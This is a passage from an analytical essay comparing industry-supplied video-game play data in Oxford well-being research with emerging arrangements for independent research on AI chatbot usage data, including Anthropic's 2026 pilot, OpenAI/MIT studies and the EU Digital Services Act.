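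In Scimex's *Spending time playing video games may not impact your wellbeing*, the Royal Society said that the 2022 team had asked players to donate their play data. The word "donate" can be confusing here, because the players gave permission but the publishers supplied the records. Under the arrangement Zendle and Wardle describe, a company could not stop a study by declining to take part.

An Xbox study shows that researchers can get play data without an agreement with the company. Zendle, Ballou and four colleagues followed 414 players for 12 weeks using data they collected automatically from an online service. They found no practically significant relation between play time and well-being, according to the abstract reproduced in University XP's *Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime*. It is therefore unlikely that the other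 studies found so weak a relation only because companies supplied their data.

These methods also have limits. The owner of an interface can change it or shut it down, and users have to do more of the work. In Open Play, only 172 surveyed participants supplied usable phone screenshots. The Steam records covered at most a year, while those from Nintendo and Microsoft covered 42 months and recorded the start and end of each session. Some historical data exists only inside companies, so a researcher who refuses to deal with companies may have to do without it.

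The critics accept this. Zendle and Wardle oppose a moratorium on working with industry, and so does Xiao. Both articles disclose that their authors have benefited from industry data. The Oxford researchers have also moved towards the critics' position. The 2025 Nintendo paper describes deals between companies and research teams as "not scalable" and access as unfairly distributed. Open Play combines such deals with open tools.

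### How much of the objection remains

The later studies protect well against interference after a project has begun. Independent recruitment stops a company from choosing the sample, and preregistration makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing an unwelcome result. Public data let outsiders check the results, though not the company's original records.

Pre-censorship is harder to rule out because it happens before researchers have a plan to register or data to publish. Open Play offers some evidence against it. The researchers asked participants about symptoms of gaming disorder and publicly predicted that late-night play would go with worse sleep and lower well-being. A team anxious to please Nintendo and Microsoft would be unlikely to choose either topic.

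None of these studies obtained records of real-money spending. The *PowerWash Simulator* data included purchases, but players made them with credits earned in the game. The studies also recruited only adults, although much of the public concern is about children. The papers do not say whether the companies refused to provide such data or the researchers never asked for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether pre-censorship contributed to these gaps.

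Access has also remained limited to a small group of researchers. Vuorre and Przybylski co-wrote the 2021 study and all four successors that used company cooperation. *All bang, little buck* (Ballou, 2026) still described the data that game companies collect as rarely accessible to independent researchers. Anyone can now reanalyse the Open Play files, but a researcher who needs information missing from them, such as the names of the Xbox games, still has to persuade the company to share it.

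## Applying the model to data on how people use AI

Companies that run AI chatbots hold the records that outsiders need to study how these products affect people, much as game companies did in 2020. Researchers can observe some behaviour on social media because people post in public. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the civil liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that people use chatbots in private, one-to-one exchanges. At the time, Nicholas knew of no AI company that had shared usage data with outside researchers. AI companies now regularly publish their own reports on usage, but Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who co-leads a project to analyse real AI conversations, says "there is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*).

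Nicholas looked for precedents in clinical trials, electricity use and social media. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that wants researchers to have access to chat records, cites a British health database, an American drug-safety system and a European genetics archive. Neither list includes games, so the case for the 2021 study as a precedent for AI depends on how similar the two situations are.

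Przybylski, one of the study's authors, has also had a formal tie to an AI company. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of experts to advise it on well-being, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists him among the eight members. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed only six people and no longer included him. The page gives no reason. The appointment came more than four years after the games paper, so it does not affect that study's independence, but it is relevant to anything he says about how AI companies should share data.

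### Anthropic's pilot

The closest equivalent to the games deal is a pilot that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, ran with three outside groups in 2026. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, a different group from the one that studied games, examined how people feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time AI saves programmers.

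Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. The partnerships began in February with groups that Anthropic already knew. Anthropic drew up an agreement with each group and gave them a guide to Anthropic Insights, its tool for analysing conversations. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user. Claude read each conversation in a sample and answered the questions. The tool tallied the multiple-choice answers and sorted the open-ended ones into clusters by similarity. Claude wrote a short description of each cluster, and the tool dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

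The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions, and the company then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per study from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and the other two came from the ordinary chatbot. The samples excluded customers on business plans. The researchers received the tallies, the group descriptions and the number of conversations in each group, but did not see the Claude conversations themselves.

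Anthropic's staff read every group description before passing it on. Depending on the study, they removed or altered 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the researchers why. These figures exclude one question from the Oxford study. Anthropic withdrew that entire question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

Anthropic also asked a lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In August, Anthropic published the same grouped results the researchers had received.

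The pilot took about six months. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* calls it resource-intensive and slow by an AI lab's standards. Only the Stanford group had finished its write-up by then. Academics may find six months quick, since the Oxford study's talks with game companies began the year before its first survey. The need for privacy review also limited the research. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks of repeated runs, whereas the outside groups had to finalize theirs using WildChat. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data.

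### How the terms compare

| | Games study | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Oxford; the companies reviewed the design | The outside groups, with technical advice from Anthropic |
| Consent | Survey respondents agreed to the use of their play records | Anthropic describes no separate request to users |
| What researchers received | Session records for each player | Grouped results |
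| Linkage to survey answers | Yes, by hashed ID | No |
| Company's rights over publication | Not disclosed | Review on four stated grounds |
| What the public can download | Data on individual players | The same grouped results |

Anthropic was more open about its terms than the game companies were. It had the right to review the research for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The right to review for accuracy is the easiest to abuse, because a company could call any unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic says it asked for corrections only to descriptions of its tool's methodology, and that the agreements explicitly allowed the groups to publish inconvenient findings. But its staff had the final say over which results the researchers received.

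The games study had a stronger basis in consent than Anthropic's pilot, although Electronic Arts also sent records of people who had never answered the survey. In the pilot, the programmers in METR's sample had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, which is a different purpose from outside research.

The two arrangements differ most in whether researchers can link usage to other information about the same person. The games researchers could compare a player's hours with that player's mood. Grouped results might show what share of conversations concerned legal advice, but not who held them or how those people were feeling, so nobody could repeat the 2021 design with such data. Anthropic intended this limit. Its privacy standard requires that nobody can match the published data to information about the same person held elsewhere, and the games researchers did that kind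 of matching with players' permission. A company could instead join usage to survey answers on its own servers and release only the resulting statistics, but the pilot did not include a survey.

The Oxford group instead had to use Claude to infer how users felt from their conversations. Early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warmer. But Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same text, so a friendly tone could have raised both ratings. According to Anthropic's guidance, the company's original tests of the tool checked how well it identified topics, not emotions. The guidance also warns that group descriptions tend to overstate problems and cannot show how common a harm is.

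The researchers could not check such judgements against the conversations, but the games researchers had the individual records, which is how they found faulty clocks and overlapping sessions.

Grouping can also hide the people at greatest risk. The tool already drops small groups, and after the Imperial College audit Anthropic planned to raise the minimum number of users substantially. The higher minimum will protect privacy but make rare patterns of use harder to see.

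### Joining ChatGPT records to surveys

OpenAI had already linked chatbot use to survey answers. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues studied people who talked to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. The four primary authors worked at OpenAI, and the seven contributing authors were at the MIT Media Lab. The team compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

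In November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up on ChatGPT's website to invite both groups to answer 11 questions about how they saw the chatbot. It received 4,076 responses and linked them to its internal user IDs. Automated classifiers labelled the voice conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or requests for support, so no person had to read them. The classifiers covered more than 3 million conversations across the project.

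The analysis linking survey answers to these labels covered only about 400 people, because it was limited to respondents who held most of their conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed signs of emotional involvement in a larger share of their conversations. Most power users rarely or never showed any given sign, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations, which averages alone would not have revealed.

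With this method, a company can link usage to survey answers without anyone reading the conversations. But the survey asked about people's relationship with ChatGPT, whereas the games survey measured their general mood. The ChatGPT survey also had its own selection problem. It appeared only on the website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

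The project also included a randomised trial, which MIT Media Lab's team conducted, according to the lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people through an online research platform, and 981 completed the study. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation. They had preregistered their questions and obtained explicit consent to analyse individual data.

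Participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial. They chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so, as with the games finding, longer use could be either a cause or an effect of these differences.

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first in which outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The OpenAI project came more than a year earlier and included outside academics, but OpenAI employees led the paper and were closely involved in the trial. Anthropic's claim is plausible if "independent" means that the outside group chooses the questions and draws the conclusions. The OpenAI project had already gone further on linkage, however.

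### Why conversations are harder to share than play times

A play log records when someone played, whereas a conversation with a chatbot may reveal an illness, a sexual interest or an employer's source code. Replacing an account name with a hashed ID does little to protect someone who has typed their own name or described a recognisable event. Conversations can also reveal secrets about relatives or colleagues who never used the chatbot.

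Companies also have commercial reasons to keep conversations private. Nicholas describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained a model for only $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A rival could use chat records in the same way, whereas play times would not help it build a competing game. Researchers could also face legal trouble if they receive illegal images that users have generated.

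Even a full transcript may leave out important context. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks an AI to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The user may need help with an awkward message or may be planning a scam.

The 2021 study did not need data on what players did in their games. A chatbot company could repeat its basic design by sending researchers the start and end times of consenting users' sessions, linked to their survey answers by hashed ID. Exact times can help identify people, so daily totals would be safer.

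But such a study would treat an hour of debugging code the same as an hour of confiding in a chatbot. Automated labels like OpenAI's could separate these uses without the company releasing the text of conversations, provided that someone had checked that the labels were accurate.

### How many people such a study would need

In the games study, play time explained about 1% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Suppose that chatbot use has an equally weak link with well-being. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a link that exists. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people they need is approximately:

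*n* = ((1.96 + 0.842) / artanh(*r*))² + 3

*r* is the correlation, and artanh is a standard transformation that makes its sampling error easier to calculate. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.842 from the desired power. For a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 783 people.

In the 2021 study, 0.74% of *Animal Crossing* invitations and 0.19% of *Plants vs. Zombies* invitations led to a usable case. At those rates, getting usable data from 783 people would take between 106,000 and 418,000 invitations. Detecting a correlation of only 0.05 would take about four times as many.

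A large AI company could easily send that many invitations. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues. But a bigger mailing would not remove selection effects, and could make researchers more likely to report a false link. Suppose that chatbot use has no link with loneliness, but lonely heavy users are especially likely to answer the survey, creating a correlation of 0.05 among respondents. With 783 respondents, researchers would find a statistically significant link about 29% of the time. With 10,000, they would find one almost every time.

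Grouped results could help here even though researchers cannot link them to a survey. If a company published how much its users overall used the chatbot and for what purposes, researchers could check whether their respondents were typical, though they still would not know how the people who ignored the survey felt.

### From single deals to standing access

The Center for Humane Technology argues that partnerships with AI companies are one-off and time-limited, and that researchers need inside contacts even to request one. Like the critics of the games research, it warns that researchers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Anthropic's pilot partly fits this description because the company chose groups it already knew, but it has since invited other researchers to register their interest.

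The center wants AI companies to build a shared system through which researchers could query data from several chatbots. Its model is the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, in which health records stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them and researchers receive only answers to their queries. Such a system would let researchers compare products, which they could not do in Anthropic's pilot. But if it returned only grouped results, they still could not use the 2021 study's design. The center also wants researchers to be able to follow anonymised users across sessions and relate their chats to measures such as loneliness.

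It illustrates this need with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. According to court filings, he first used the chatbot for homework help and later confided in it, a change that a random sample of separate conversations would not reveal. The center advised the family's lawyers and argues that ChatGPT contributed to his death, so it is not a neutral party. A single case cannot show how often such harm occurs, but it is a good reason to collect data over time.

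Nicholas recommends that companies publish statistics on high-risk uses, help users donate their chats and test ways of giving researchers direct access. He wants public rules for approving projects and neutral outsiders to help choose them. Under his rules, companies could protect privacy, but they could not block research because it harmed their brand or demand final approval before publication. Anthropic's agreements largely meet the condition on publication, but the way it selects partners does not meet the condition that neutral outsiders help choose projects.

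Data donation does not need a new agreement with the company if users can already download their chats. It also makes it simple to link survey answers to chat records, because the same person can supply both. In 2024, Nicholas found that ChatGPT offered such downloads but several rivals did not. Researchers can instead ask participants to install software that captures their chats, but *Beyond Red Teaming*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, warns that this is expensive to build, legally risky and nearly impossible on phones. Donated data is still subject to selection effects.

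European law may soon give researchers another way to get data on how people use AI. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. Article 40 of the Act requires services with this designation to give certain data to researchers who request it. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), so as of early December, researchers cannot yet know how well the requirement will work.

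The Commission designated Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, on the same day. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that each service had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for the strictest rules. Researchers may therefore gain a legal route to some game data too, though the decision did not cover the games in the 2021 study.

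The duty may cover much less of ChatGPT than researchers want. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duty applies to the search function, whose 159.1 million users are "only a slice" of the total. Nicholas had also suggested that the law might treat chatbot conversations as private communications, which Article 40 excludes. If so, researchers might obtain data about searches but not about the long personal conversations that most concern the Center for Humane Technology.
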